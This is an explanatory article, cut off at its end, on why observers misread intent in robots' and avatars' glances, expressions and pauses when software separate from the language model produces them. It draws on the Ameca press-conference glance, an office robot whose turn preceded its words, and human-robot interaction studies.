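# Misreading Intent from the Faces, Gaze and Timing of Robots and Avatars Run by Separate Software

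## How a talking robot or avatar is put together, and why people read a mind into it

A talking robot talks with people through a physical body, and an avatar does so through an animated figure on a screen. Companies use avatars in customer service and games, and researchers have tried robots as language tutors and as conversation partners for elderly people. More and more of these systems get their words from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write a reply one small piece at a time.

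In a talking robot or avatar, programs separate from the language model, together called *embodiment software*, usually control the face, eyes, body and timing of the voice. People see a single figure and draw conclusions from its glances and pauses as they would with a person. A *cue* is any behaviour from which an observer infers a mental state, and a *decoupled signal* is a cue whose cause lies outside the language model. Someone who reads irritation in a robot's glance learns something about the language model only if something in the model caused the glance.

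### One exchange, program by program

NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out the steps between a question and its answer in Tokkio, the chip maker's avatar system, which people use through a web browser. A hotel guest, for example, might ask such an avatar whether a room with a view is free tonight.

The guest's microphone feeds a speech recogniser, which turns the sound into text while the guest is still talking. According to NVIDIA's *User Guide*, the recogniser issues provisional transcripts, each with a score for how likely it is to stay unchanged. The language model receives only the text, so any impatience in the guest's voice is lost.

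A program then has to detect that the guest has finished speaking. NVIDIA built its controller, the program that coordinates the others, on an open-source framework called Pipecat. Pipecat's *Overview* describes the current default, which developers can change. A detector responds to any pause of 0.2 seconds, and a separate model then analyses the last eight seconds of sound, including intonation, and labels the turn complete or incomplete. If the label is "incomplete" but the silence lasts more than three seconds, the software ends the turn. A guest who trails off mid-sentence can therefore face a silent avatar for three seconds while the timer runs out.

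That wait is part of the *response delay*, the time between the end of a person's turn and the start of the machine's reply. The language model can account for very little of it. In a sample log from NVIDIA, the model returned its first output about 0.04 seconds after the request. In one optional mode, the language model starts working from a provisional transcript before the guest has finished, and another component holds back the spoken reply until the guest falls silent. NVIDIA expects this to save about 300 milliseconds. When the language model is slow, a different component can fill the gap with randomly chosen acknowledgement words.

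The language model receives the transcript, the earlier turns, the developer's instructions (the prompt) and perhaps some documents from a database. It seldom receives a description of its body. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) examined the prompts in ten published studies of robots that run on language models, and none specified the robot's embodiment or the limits of its senses and movement. The sample was not exhaustive, but it included well-known robots such as Pepper, Nao and Ameca. Without such a description, a model writes "Yes, on the fourth floor" with no information about whether the robot has eyebrows or how they are moving.

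A speech synthesiser turns the sentence into sound and supplies the pitch, pace and emphasis. The sound then goes to Audio2Face-3D, the program that moves the face. Chung, Fedorov and colleagues (2025), in *Audio2Face-3D*, write the simpler of its two versions as a function:

f(A, e) → (skin, tongue, jaw, eyes)

Here A is about half a second of speech audio and e is a list of numbers representing an emotion. For each frame of animation, the network outputs one pose of the whole face. The text of the reply is not an input. The network learned its movements from camera tracking of professional actors' faces and eyes. Each actor performed some 50 to 70 sentences in emotional states ranging from joy and grief to "cheekiness". When the avatar's eyes shift mid-sentence, the movement therefore comes from how the actors' eyes moved while they made similar sounds. The animator can also set how far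 the eyes dart with a "saccade strength" control.

A developer can set the emotion e by hand or leave it to Audio2Emotion, a second network that classifies the synthetic voice as angry, disgusted, fearful, joyful, neutral or sad. It analyzes windows of about 1.9 seconds, starting a new one every half second by default. Because the network tends to assign too much confidence to a single emotion, the software cuts each window into shorter overlapping pieces and averages the results, so the face shows a blend of emotions.

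Chung and colleagues report that version 3.0 picked the right emotion label for 69% of clips in NVIDIA's own test with 27 speakers, and for 71% and 63% in two public collections. On a third collection, of recorded two-person interactions, it managed 41%, even though that test offered only four emotions. NVIDIA's *Audio2Emotion v3.0* (2025), the public description of the same network, gives a higher figure of over 80% "on clean audio". The licence forbids using the network for emotion recognition. All four test sets in the paper consist of human speech, whereas an avatar like Tokkio's has a synthetic voice, although the training data did include nearly 10,000 synthetic clips. Even a perfect classifier would only identify how the voice sounds, which the synthesiser determines.

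People change their expressions with the meaning of a conversation, but Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their network, which works from half a second of sound, produces brow and eye movements that "appear simple and fail to capture the semantic context". It also cannot produce natural movement for an avatar that is waiting or listening.

Ready-made animation fills that gap. NVIDIA's *Default Animation Graph* lists animation clips, most with a stated meaning. In the "Thinking" posture, the avatar looks around "as if to remember something or solve a problem" and avoids the camera. "Eye_Roll" lasts 2.5 seconds and expresses annoyance at something stupid or tedious. In "Sneaky_Intense", which lasts 2.1 seconds, cold eyes dart around the room, and the clip is described as "Planning something sinister, being manipulative". A one-line command starts any clip. NVIDIA's controller also includes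 components that select postures and facial gestures based on the state of the conversation, such as whether the avatar is talking or listening. The animation program adds sound-driven facial movement on top, and a renderer draws the result and sends it to the guest's screen.

Schaeff's *Build a Talking Robot with Gemini Live and Reachy Mini* describes an application for a small desk robot in which a single voice model takes in and produces sound, with no separate speech recogniser or synthesiser. The model can also issue commands, including one that plays a recorded emotion clip such as "happy" or "sad". Other code sways the head based on the outgoing audio, turns it to follow the user's face, and runs a gentle "breathing" motion when the robot is otherwise idle. After 15 seconds of silence, the application sends the model a text prompt to dance, show an emotion or do nothing. Someone at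 the desk may see a sad droop that the voice model triggered, then a sway that other code produced, and cannot tell by eye which movement came from the model.

### Where a signal comes from

Decoupled signals have four common origins. The simplest is a script, in which a designer decides in advance when the figure should look away, nod or smile. Tokkio's postures are scripted, and so was the sideways glance that the humanoid robot Ameca gave during a 2023 press conference. A scripted signal does have a meaning, but the designer chose it before the conversation began.

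Some of the timing in a robot's or avatar's behavior is a side effect that nobody chose. Khalastchi (2026), in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong*, describes an office robot whose speech and movement ran in parallel to avoid an awkward wait. As a result, it had turned away from a person before its friendly words came out, even though each component worked as its programmers intended. Silences caused by slow networks and turn-taking timers are also side effects of this kind.

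Then there is the second model's guess, as when Audio2Emotion labels a voice and the face follows. This signal is not wholly cut off from the language model, because the voice speaks the language model's words. But in a system like Tokkio the influence runs along a chain, from the model's internal state to the words, from the words to the sound, and from the sound to the face. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what can come out at the far end:

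I(state; face) ≤ I(state; words)

I(X; Y), the mutual information of X and Y, measures how much one can learn about X from Y. If the face program gets information from the language model only through the words, an expert who has read the transcript can learn nothing more about the model's state from the face, which can only repeat or distort what the words convey. In Reachy Mini, the voice model produces the sound itself, so the tone of voice could in principle carry information that a transcript lacks.

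The last origin is a hidden human operator. In a *Wizard-of-Oz study*, people out of sight control a robot that participants believe is autonomous. A gesture may then express a real mental state, such as the operator's amusement, or the operator may just be following an experimenter's script.

All four differ from a signal that software computes from the language model's internal state. Before outputting each piece of text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which a program can translate into an expression. Researchers have built at least one robot face that works this way. *Simultaneous text and gesture generation for social robots with small language models* describes a related approach, in which small add-on networks derived from the language model's architecture predict a communicative intention alongside the text. Each robot then maps that intention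 to an expression, which Furhat shows with its face and Pepper with its body. Reachy Mini's emotion clips fall between these approaches and the first four. The model selects the clip, but it does so the way it selects a word, and a system can output "sad" for the same reasons that it can write "I'm sorry to hear that".

### Why observers see one agent

The *intentional stance*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as an agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. Chess players do this when they assume that a program wants to protect its queen, and it helps them predict the program's moves however the program works internally. Capraro (2026) argues in *LLMorphism* that language makes people especially prone to take this stance, because for most of history almost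 everything that produced fluent, responsive language was a person. Capraro also cites Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon (2000), who showed that people apply social rules and expectations to computers even when they know the machines are artificial.

Taking the intentional stance toward a chess program carries little risk of error, since its moves are its only behaviour. Taking it toward a talking robot also assumes that one set of beliefs and desires lies behind both what the robot says and where it looks. That assumption is roughly true of people, but it fails for a robot whose words and glances come from separate programs. Even so, people perceive robots as wholes, as Ashok and colleagues note.

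People readily explain a robot's actions in terms of a mind, even when the robot looks little like a human. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a wheeled machine with a gripper, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Each participant wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for ten of its actions. Most explanations referred to mental capacities whichever robot was pictured, and the share rose with human likeness. However, the coding was generous. It counted "The fridge was empty" as attributing perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as attributing desire, but people can say either without believing that the robot has a mind. Participants seldom mentioned feelings, so the study is better evidence that people explain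 robots by what they perceive and want than that people see them as annoyed or hurt. A still picture also gave participants little that could mislead them about a robot's feelings.

Moving eyes give people more to interpret. In conversation people often look away, which researchers call *gaze aversion*. Andrist, Tan and colleagues (2014), in *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Humanlike Robots*, list three of its functions: it signals mental effort, regulates how intimate the conversation feels, and helps manage whose turn it is to speak. They then built gaze aversion into robots to serve some of the same functions. Mishra, Offrede and colleagues (2023), in *Does a robot’s gaze aversion affect human gaze aversion?*, add that people also look away to avoid long stretches of mutual gaze. Looking away is therefore an ambiguous sign of thought even in a person, and a robot may do it because an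 engineer wanted the robot to appear to be thinking.

People's response to a machine's gaze seems to be partly automatic. In *Investigating Mutual Gaze*, Drewes, Dinc and Alt (2026) had 17 people use both an avatar that reacted to their gaze and one that did not. Eye tracking showed that the reactive avatar changed how people moved their eyes and led to more episodes of mutual gaze, an effect the researchers describe as subconscious. The group was small, and eye movements do not reveal what the participants believed about the avatar. Still, the results suggest that knowing how an avatar works may not be enough to stop the response.

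### What counts as a misreading

A *misreading* occurs when an observer infers from a cue a state or intention that did not cause it. Establishing a misreading requires checking whether the observer saw the behaviour correctly, whether they inferred a state or intention from it, and whether that state or intention caused it.

People can go wrong before they infer anything, by mistaking a blink for a wince or missing the movement altogether. When Ashok and colleagues asked 27 specialists at a workshop about robot personality, one group answered that "Subtle cues are often missed." Other viewers see the movement accurately and infer nothing from it, and someone who says "it looked to the left" has not misread anything.

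Cause is harder to judge, because an inference can be true and still be a misreading. Suppose a developer makes Tokkio switch to the "Thinking" posture whenever a transcript goes to the language model. An observer who concludes that a reply is coming is right for a good reason, because the same event started both the posture and the reply. But if the observer concludes that the question was difficult, that is a misreading, and would be right only by luck, because the posture would have been the same for a request to add two and two. When a hidden operator controls the robot or avatar, real amusement may have caused its smile, but the observer is mistaken to attribute that amusement to the machine rather than to the operator in the next room.

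None of this depends on whether language models have feelings. Even if one did have something like annoyance, an eye roll would be no sign of it if the controller started the movement because the conversation had entered a certain state. Identifying the cause requires knowledge of the software, which people in front of a robot rarely have. Khalastchi could identify it for the office robot because his own consortium had built the system and knew which programs ran in parallel.

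## Ameca's sideways glance at a 2023 press conference

On 7 July 2023, nine humanoid robots faced reporters in Geneva at the end of the AI for Good summit, organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The moderator said the aim was to show what such robots could do and "perhaps the limitations", according to the UN's *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023). One of the nine was Ameca, a robot with pale blue eyes and an unusually mobile face, built by the British company Engineered Arts. Its creator, Will Jackson, sat beside it. Ameca's words came from OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

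According to the transcript in Slashdot's *Nine AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Hold Press Conference at UN Summit*, a reporter from Qatar needed four attempts to ask the question that made the event famous. Ameca cut off the first with "What do you mean?" and the third with "Hi there. How can I help you?" On the fourth, the reporter asked whether Ameca intended to rebel against its boss and creator. The robot paused and its eyes moved. "I'm not sure why you would think that," it answered. It said its creator had been "nothing but kind" and that it was very happy with its situation. As the moderator began to close the event, Ameca cut in again with "It's okay. No need to apologize."

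### What reporters saw in the look

Business Insider's *An AI robot gave a side-eye and dodged the question* (2023) called Ameca's look "pointed" and its reply snarky, and raised the question of whether a humanoid robot can make a Freudian slip. Benzinga's *AI Robot Gives Strange Response* (2023) said the robot's expression made it seem irritated by the question. Tangermann, in *Realistic Robot Awkwardly Dodges Question When Asked If It Will Rebel*, wrote that Ameca's expressions "may have given away its true intentions". Ward, in *Did an AI Lie About Rebelling Against Humans at Geneva AI Summit?*, found nothing wrong with the words but thought the same look on a human face might make people question the person's motives.

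Some of the coverage was playful. Tangermann called the moment hilarious, and Benzinga wrote only that the robot appeared irritated. The coverage is good evidence of which states of mind the look suggested, but not of how many people believed Ameca had them.

The writers also disagreed about the movement itself. Business Insider reported that Ameca glanced sideways before answering. Ward, citing reporters in the room, wrote that it looked at Jackson partway through the answer, whereas Benzinga said it looked at the reporter. Tangermann described its eyes moving back and forth, as if the robot were squirming. These accounts cannot all be right, so at least one writer probably got the movement wrong before interpreting it.

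### Jackson's explanation

Jackson replied by email the following Monday. He told Fortune (*No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people*, 2023) that GPT-3 needed about two seconds to process a question and put together an answer. A robot that stayed still for that long might seem to have frozen or not heard the question, so Engineered Arts programmed Ameca to break eye contact and look up to the left while it waited. Jackson said that people do this too and understand it as a sign that the robot is "thinking".

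Jackson said the thinking look came across as side-eye because the company had brought a desktop version of Ameca and placed it low, so when its eyes went up, it still seemed to be making eye contact. His explanation also appears in Business Insider's *No, that AI robot didn't side-eye a question* (2023).

The geometry is plausible. If a viewer is three metres away and their eyes are half a metre higher than the robot's, their face is nine or ten degrees above the robot's level line of sight. An upward glance of that size would point at the viewer's face, but over the head of someone at the robot's own height. The leftward part of the movement also matters, because if the head stays still, the eyes swing towards people on the robot's left while the face points elsewhere, which is roughly what "side-eye" means. Someone directly in front should have had a weaker impression of side-eye.

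### How well the explanation holds up

Jackson had a commercial interest in dispelling the idea that his robot resented him. Engineered Arts does not appear to have released a log of the exchange or the code for the glance, so outsiders cannot confirm that the script ran at that moment. The company's current documentation, *Tritium AI*, describes software that shifts the robot's face between emotional states during conversation and turns its attention to whoever is speaking, but does not show what software ran in 2023.

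Fortune paraphrased Jackson as denying that Ameca is capable of emotive responses such as sarcastic eye rolls. As a claim about the hardware, this is hard to square with the company's own advertising of Ameca's "advanced facial expression". The claim is defensible only if it means that GPT-3 did not send a command for an eye roll.

The explanation also assumes that there was a wait to fill, which there would not have been if staff had written the answer beforehand. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday's *Humanoid robots say they could be better leaders* (2023), the organisers did not say how far people had scripted the robots' answers. ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* calls the questions and answers "spontaneous, unscripted". In Ameca's case the transcript supports ITU. Ameca responded to half-finished questions, and when a Reuters reporter asked when robots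 would "hit the mainstream", it gave the assurance "No hitting involved", which nobody would have prepared.

The organisers told reporters that any lag came from the internet connection, according to both Newsday and DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023). Jackson instead attributed the two seconds to the model. Both explanations can be true, because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers and each question had to travel there and back. Whatever the cause, the robot would have needed something to do with its eyes during the delay.

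The timing of the glance also supports Jackson's account, if most reports are right that Ameca looked aside before it answered. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a system in which a language model chooses a robot's facial expressions and inserts them at marked points in the text of a reply. Those expressions accompany the reply, whereas on Jackson's account the model was still working when Ameca glanced aside. If Ward's version is correct and Ameca looked aside in the middle of its answer, it is harder to rule out that the model chose the expression.

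The back-and-forth movement Tangermann described does not fit well with a single look up to the left. It might have come from software that tracked several people's faces, or from idle motion. Either would also be a decoupled signal, so it would not support the reading of "true intentions" any better.

A better test of Jackson's explanation needs no help from Engineered Arts, because Slashdot links to a 40-minute video of the press conference. In it, Ameca answers several other questions, including one on poverty and inequality. If Jackson is right, Ameca should give the same look before harmless answers whenever it has to wait. If the look came only before the answer about rebellion, that would be evidence against his explanation. Fortune and Business Insider printed the explanation without making this comparison.

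Jackson is probably right about the script. The behaviour he describes is a standard technique, and the robot in *Applying General Turn-taking Models* does nearly the same thing, looking away along a random diagonal when it starts to generate a response. If so, observers who saw irritation, dishonesty or hidden intentions in the glance misread it, though they could have correctly inferred that an answer was coming.

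Jackson added that language models "do not have emotions, or intentions either good or bad". His explanation of the glance does not depend on this much broader claim, because a scripted eye movement is not evidence for or against a language model having emotions or intentions.

### Why engineers script a glance

The idea of using gaze in this way comes from studies of people. Andrist, Mutlu and Gleicher, in *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Virtual Agents*, filmed 24 pairs of strangers talking about films for about five minutes. Coders marked every time someone looked away and judged from the context what purpose it served. People looked away at the start of 73% of their utterances, beginning about a second before they spoke. When they appeared to be thinking, they looked away for three and a half seconds on average. The direction varied with the purpose:

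| Apparent purpose | Up | Down | To the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 39.3% | 29.4% | 31.3% |
| Managing turns | 21.3% | 29.5% | 49.2% |
| Regulating intimacy | 13.7% | 28.8% | 57.5% |

Upward looks therefore made up almost three times as large a share when people seemed to be thinking as when they seemed to be easing the intimacy of the conversation. Engineered Arts had picked a sensible direction. But most reporters in Geneva described a sideways look, which people favoured when they were easing intimacy. The low table may have turned a fairly good sign of thought into a better sign of social discomfort.

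The researchers then built these timings into animated characters and tested them on 24 people, in three groups of eight. One group met characters that looked away at the right moments, another met characters that never looked away, and the third met characters with the timings reversed, which looked away when they should have made eye contact. In one task, participants put five questions to Norman, a simply drawn trainee for a library help desk, who waited 4 to 10 seconds before each answer. The experimenters had told them to repeat a question if they thought Norman had not understood or was not going to reply. People waited significantly longer before repeating themselves when Norman looked away at the right moments than when he stared or his timings were reversed.

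Andrist and colleagues measured patience and inferred from it that people perceived Norman as thinking. But when participants in another task rated a different character's answers to job interview questions, well-timed glances made no significant difference to how thoughtful the answers seemed (p = 0.98 against reversed timings and 0.97 against a fixed gaze). The researchers suggest that people may respond to the cue in the moment without attributing thought to the character when they reflect on it later.

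Their 2014 follow-up used a Nao robot, which has no movable eyes and had to turn its whole head to look away. This time, with 30 participants, Andrist and colleagues found that looking away did make the robot appear more thoughtful and helped it keep its turn. Participants also perceived the movements as intentional. That is useful to an engineer who wants to cover a delay, but it also means people can hold the movement against the robot, which they would be unlikely to do if it seemed involuntary.

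In *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026), 18 people in virtual reality headsets talked to Alex, an avatar that ran on a Google language model and took about two seconds to reply, almost as long as Ameca. During the wait Alex stood idle, said something like "Hmm", had a loading spinner over his head, or made a thinking gesture (tapping his fingers, or folding his arms and looking around). On a five-point scale of how alive he seemed, the gestures scored 4.22, standing idle 3.67, the spoken fillers 3.44 and the spinner 3.39, but the difference between the gestures and standing idle was not statistically significant. One participant said that it "felt polite to wait" when Alex looked as if he was thinking.

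Arora and colleagues advise designers to hide the system and have the character do things like "gazing upward thoughtfully", a movement they did not test on its own. Their setting was also friendly. Alex played a childhood friend in a café, and the participants, who had to find out a few facts about his life, had no reason to suspect him of anything.

### The same look after a loaded question

A designer makes a robot look away because people associate the movement with thought. Andrist, Mutlu and Gleicher also mention associations with discomfort, inattention and deceit, and cite earlier work in which people made less eye contact while answering embarrassing questions. A person might look away before answering "What is nine times twelve?" because the arithmetic is hard, and before answering "Are you planning to betray your boss?" because the question is awkward or the honest answer is yes.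 The pause can also raise suspicion, since delay alone can change how people judge a speaker. A script triggered by the wait treats both questions alike, so any difference in what the glance seems to mean comes from the viewer's interpretation.

Other thinking expressions are ambiguous in the same way. In *How an Android Expresses “Now Loading…”*, Namba, Sato and colleagues (2024) filmed 40 people answering difficult questions and copied one common expression, a furrowed brow with narrowed eyes, onto an android called Nikola. In an online study, 89 people watched clips and rated the furrowed face about two points higher than a motionless one on a seven-point scale of whether the robot was thinking about its answer.

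When viewers described Nikola's state of mind in their own words, the results were much less clear. Of 168 descriptions of the furrowed face, the researchers classed 34 as serious thought and 25 as a response to a difficult question, but half as either depressed feeling (43) or aggressive feeling (41). With a smile added, the face drew 20 descriptions of scorn and 26 of "brewing mischief". Of the 168 descriptions of the motionless face, 79 were of an unconcerned robot. The rating scale missed most of these impressions because it was about thinking.

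These questions covered heavy topics, politics and the pandemic, but did not accuse the robot of anything. The results therefore show how ambiguous a thinking face is, but not how much a hostile question affects the way viewers read it. Measuring that would require showing viewers the same glance after a harmless question and after an accusing one.

One possible remedy is to limit when the robot glances away. In *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021), a robot could look down to one side to give the impression of thinking, but at most twice in a session and never for two questions in a row. The researchers preferred to keep the look for questions that called for reflection, and gave "how do you feel?" as an example of one that did not. A similar rule might have prevented the misreading of Ameca's glance, but someone or something has to judge the question before the answer is ready. In that study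 a person could do it, because the robot's lines came from a Wizard-of-Oz interface. A drawback is that viewers have better grounds for thinking the look means something if the robot looks away only at selected questions.

A signal that the system is busy, such as a light or a spinner, would be much harder to mistake for resentment. But Arora and colleagues' participants disliked the spinner. They rated Alex's human likeness 3.00 out of five with the spinner and 3.83 with the gestures, and one complained that the loading icon "took away authenticity from the environment".

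## An office robot that seemed to sulk

Alice, the office robot in Khalastchi's account, has no face. Ynetnews' *Smart machines that walk, walk and work with you* calls it a "cart-like" assistant. The firm Cogniteam assembled it from a wheeled base, a depth camera, a laser scanner, a small computer and microphones for an Israeli research consortium on human-robot interaction. The consortium deliberately chose robots that did not look human but tried to make their behaviour seem natural.

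During a demonstration, Alice cheerfully invited a man who was looking at his phone to play a game. He replied, "Maybe later." Alice turned until its side faced him, and stopped. Then it said "No worries, it's all good", waited a little longer, and drove off. Khalastchi thought the pause and the turned body made the reassurance sound like wounded pride.

### How the turn got ahead of the words

Alice's software deliberately kept words and movements separate. The language model could match a person's phrasing to a request that the application already handled, reason over stored facts about people and objects, and reword replies. Only handlers that the developers had approved could move the robot, so the language model contributed to Alice's sentence, but a handler produced the turn. Khalastchi illustrates the danger of letting a language model control movement by describing a demonstration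 without a robot. Asked for a plan to "ram Bob", ChatGPT produced a plausible sequence of approaching and driving.

In the original version, a configuration file made Alice reply and then turn away. The team later had a language model reword the replies to suit the conversation, which took time, particularly when the model ran on local hardware. To avoid an awkward silence while Alice waited for the text, the team let it prepare its speech and move at the same time. The turn did not depend on the text, so it finished first.

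Khalastchi gives the order of events but no times. The times in this table are invented to show how the change worked:

| Seconds after "Maybe later" | Fixed reply, then turn | Reworded reply, turn in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Alice faces the man and starts its reply | Alice starts to turn while the model writes |
| 2 | The reply ends and the turn starts | The turn ends; Alice stands still, side-on and silent |
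| 3.5 | The turn ends and Alice drives off | Alice starts to say "No worries, it's all good" |
| 5 | | The reply ends and Alice waits |
| 6 | | Alice drives off |

Alice stopped halfway through leaving because the drive away still came after the speech. Khalastchi does not explain the last pause, after the speech.

The language model's slowness did contribute to the first pause, but it is no evidence of the model's attitude to the man, because the model would probably have needed about as long to reword a reply to "Yes, I'd love to". The pause and the early turn were side effects of scheduling, so it would be a mistake to infer hurt feelings from them.

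The handler ended the encounter because the man had declined, the model supplied a friendly sentence, and the wheels turned the robot by the right amount. Testing each part separately would have revealed no fault. The problem was the sequence, because people attach meaning to the order in which someone says goodbye and looks away. *Explorations in engagement for humans and robots* describes a robot that follows the usual order by offering to end the interaction, going through standard American goodbyes, and looking away at the end. If a speaker looks away first, they already seem finished with the conversation, and kind words after that can sound like an attempt to hide annoyance.

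Voice assistants without bodies can have a similar fault. Isaac_Huntsman described one case in *We need to talk about pre-tool-call speech*, a thread on a forum for LiveKit, a toolkit for building voice assistants. He complained that a chat history showed the assistant looking something up before saying "let me look that up for you". Another participant checked the code and found no setting that let developers delay an action until the speech had finished playing. One thread can't show how common the fault is, but it shows that a log can also have the order wrong.

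### Whether anyone thought Alice was hurt

Khalastchi worked on the system and is therefore a good source on what caused the episode, although the paper prints no timestamps from it. The episode is much weaker evidence of what people inferred. It shows a cue that could mislead people, but no one is known to have been misled. Only Khalastchi described Alice as hurt, and treated the idea as a joke. The paper does not report what the man thought, and he may not have seen the turn because he had been looking at his phone. The paper also gives no count of how often Alice turned too early, or how often it did so without anyone finding it odd.

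Another part of Alice's software made it more reasonable than it seems to think the robot was sulking. The developers could add a politeness checker, which responded to a rude request by slowing Alice's speech or making it back away while shaking its body from side to side. A polite request could produce faster speech and livelier movement. Ynetnews also reported that Alice might refuse a task if it detected disrespect. Someone who had seen these responses would have learned that slow speech and withdrawal meant displeasure, because in those cases a designer had chosen them to show it. When a slow language model and an early turn accidentally produced similar behavior, that person would have had more reason than a stranger to infer displeasure, but the inference would still have been wrong.

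Better evidence comes from a different robot that stopped at the wrong moments. In *Movement acts in breakdown situations*, Schulz, Soma and Holthaus (2021) had 38 people tidy up cups with Fetch, a wheeled robot with a camera in its head, to compare two ways of speeding up and slowing down. But Fetch's navigation software sometimes had trouble finding a path, and the robot stood still while its head moved up and down. If it had found no path after 25 seconds, it spun through a full circle and tried again. This happened 68 times, in about 9% of its moves, and 31 of the 38 participants saw at least one such fault.

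After each round, participants wrote their opinions of how the robot had handled the task, and they explained its pauses differently. One wrote that Fetch had "checked surroundings very well before moving back", another that it seemed to take longer to make a decision, and a third that the delay gave "an impression of slight confusion". A participant who saw the spin wrote that the robot had "lost control", while another wanted to go over and check on it. One man found Fetch more confused after a fault and "more confident" after a round without one.

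Some of these people were nearly right. Fetch was computing a path, and its head moved so that the camera could help with navigation, so "seemed to scan its surroundings more" is a fair description. The same participant also credited the robot with taking more precautions, which it was not doing. "Confused" could be accurate if it referred to the software failing to find a route rather than to a feeling. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they often could not tell whether participants meant such words literally or just had no better ones.

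Participants seldom mentioned feelings. The researchers classed 51 comments as treating Fetch as sentient, but coded only six of these as about mood or emotion, compared with 15 about checking or recognising things and 13 about hesitating or waiting. One participant thought the robot "looked sad on the last go". If people responded to Alice in the same way, most would take its pause for hesitation or computation. However, Fetch never spoke and had not just been turned down. People have little reason to read hurt pride into a pause alone, but "No worries, it's all good" after a refusal draws attention to the man's rejection of the robot. Khalastchi did not compare the two orderings with an audience, so the size of the effect is unknown.

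### The visitor who had already arrived

Alice's timing caused another embarrassment on the morning of a consortium meeting. The team had loaded photographs of the expected visitors the evening before so that Alice could recognise them, and that morning the host asked Alice to let him know when the consortium manager arrived. The manager came and found the host, and the two were already talking when Alice drove up about ninety seconds later. It told the host that the manager was here, then asked the manager about his grandchildren.

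The announcement was true, but it would have been useful only a minute and a half earlier. Alice's software had recorded the request and the event that should trigger the announcement, but not the announcement's purpose, so it could not detect that the host no longer needed it. Khalastchi compares this to a known type of software bug, in which a program checks a condition and then acts after the condition has changed. Someone watching might have concluded that Alice could not see the manager or was being pompous. Putting speech and movement in the right order would not have helped, since Alice already approached, turned and spoke in a sensible sequence.

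The people present laughed. Khalastchi warns that laughter at an awkward mistake is easy to confuse with approval. A robot that learns from people's reactions could therefore learn to repeat a mistake because people found it funny. Alice's software had a component that learned from reactions, adjusting how often the robot used different expressions according to the feedback it detected.

### An ordering rule and what it costs

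For the "No worries" problem, Khalastchi proposes an "execution contract", an explicit rule that the program that carries out actions must enforce. For Alice, the rule could be that the reassurance must begin before the turn does, or that the two form a single act with a common schedule. It would apply only where the order of actions has a social meaning. A robot can load a map while it talks, and making every action wait for the others would create new awkward pauses.

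Designers of animated characters have had a notation for such rules for years. The *BML 1.0 Standard* defines the Behavior Markup Language, in which a developer sends a character a block of behaviours such as a sentence, a nod and a gaze shift. The behaviours all start together, whatever their order in the list, unless the developer specifies otherwise. The developer can do this by tying the start of one behaviour to the end of another, or by adding a "before" or "after" constraint, for example that the character's gaze must reach a person before the speech starts. A developer can also mark behaviours as required, so that the character performs none of the block if one of them fails.

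This notation would have prevented Alice's early turn even if the developer hadn't specified an order, as long as the sentence and the turn were in one block. The block has to contain the text of the sentence, so the developer's program could not have sent the block until the language model had finished writing that text. Alice would then have turned while speaking, which is less polite than speaking first but looks much less like sulking.

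The price of the rule is easy to work out. Let w be the wait until the speech is ready, s the length of the speech and r the length of the turn. If Alice turns while it prepares its speech, and drives off once both are finished, it leaves after

max(w + s, r)

seconds. If the turn starts just after the first word, it leaves after about

w + max(s, r)

seconds. When the turn takes no longer than the sentence, the two come to the same thing. The ordering rule then costs no time at all, because Alice was going to wait for its words before driving off in any case. What it does cost is w seconds in which a silent robot stands facing someone who has just turned it down. People can read things into that silence as well, which is why Engineered Arts had Ameca look away while it waited.

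On current robots, w can be long. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction*, built a system for the humanoid robot Sophia that times its facial movements and gestures to its speech. The software cuts the speech into short pieces and holds each one back until the matching facial movement is ready. It schedules gestures by how much speech it has produced, so a gesture cannot run far ahead of the words. Over 40 short stretches of dialogue, Sophia started to answer an average of 5.2 seconds after the person stopped talking. The system took about 3.3 seconds to work out what to say and do, and 1.9 seconds to produce the speech and facial movements.

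When the software instead generated the speech and the facial animation one after the other, the wait was 13.9 seconds. Much of the delay from synchronizing a robot's signals therefore depends on whether the software can process them piece by piece. Cheng and colleagues did not time a version that played the speech without waiting for the face, so their figures do not show how much delay synchronization alone adds.

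Chen and Bian (2026), in *Real-Time Synchronized Interaction Framework for Emotion-Aware Humanoid Robots*, come closer to isolating the delay that coordination adds. Their software predicts how long a sentence will last and stretches or shortens the gestures of a small Nao robot to fit. Switching this on cut the average gap between gesture and speech from 388 to 218 milliseconds. It also raised the delay in execution from 60 to 85 milliseconds, an increase nobody would notice. But the software was aligning gestures within a sentence, and the figures leave out most of the wait for a language model to write one. For a robot like Alice, a faster model or a few stock replies for simple refusals would shorten the silence more than better coordination would.

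Khalastchi also proposes a review procedure, TRACE (trigger, rationale, assumptions, constraints and effects), to find such faults before or after a robot is deployed in public. An engineer picks one action that people will notice and records what triggers it, what it is for, what evidence it relies on and what must happen before it. The engineer then changes one premise, such as how long the reply takes, and follows the change through the software to see whether it can still alter the action in time. In Alice's case, the delay could be observed, but no program was set up to make the turn wait until after the words.

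Khalastchi applied TRACE to three cases from the consortium's own work and one from another team's published robot, which was sent to remind someone to take their medication. If a closed door delayed the robot and the person took the medication in the meantime, the published plan would still have the robot deliver the reminder, even though its code included a way to ask first. Khalastchi presents these as worked examples, not as a measure of how many faults TRACE catches. The team already knew what had gone wrong in the two Alice episodes. A harder test would be to give TRACE to engineers who had just added a language model to a robot and see whether they asked what the robot's body would be doing while the model was still generating text.

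## Delays taken for dishonesty, inattention or thought

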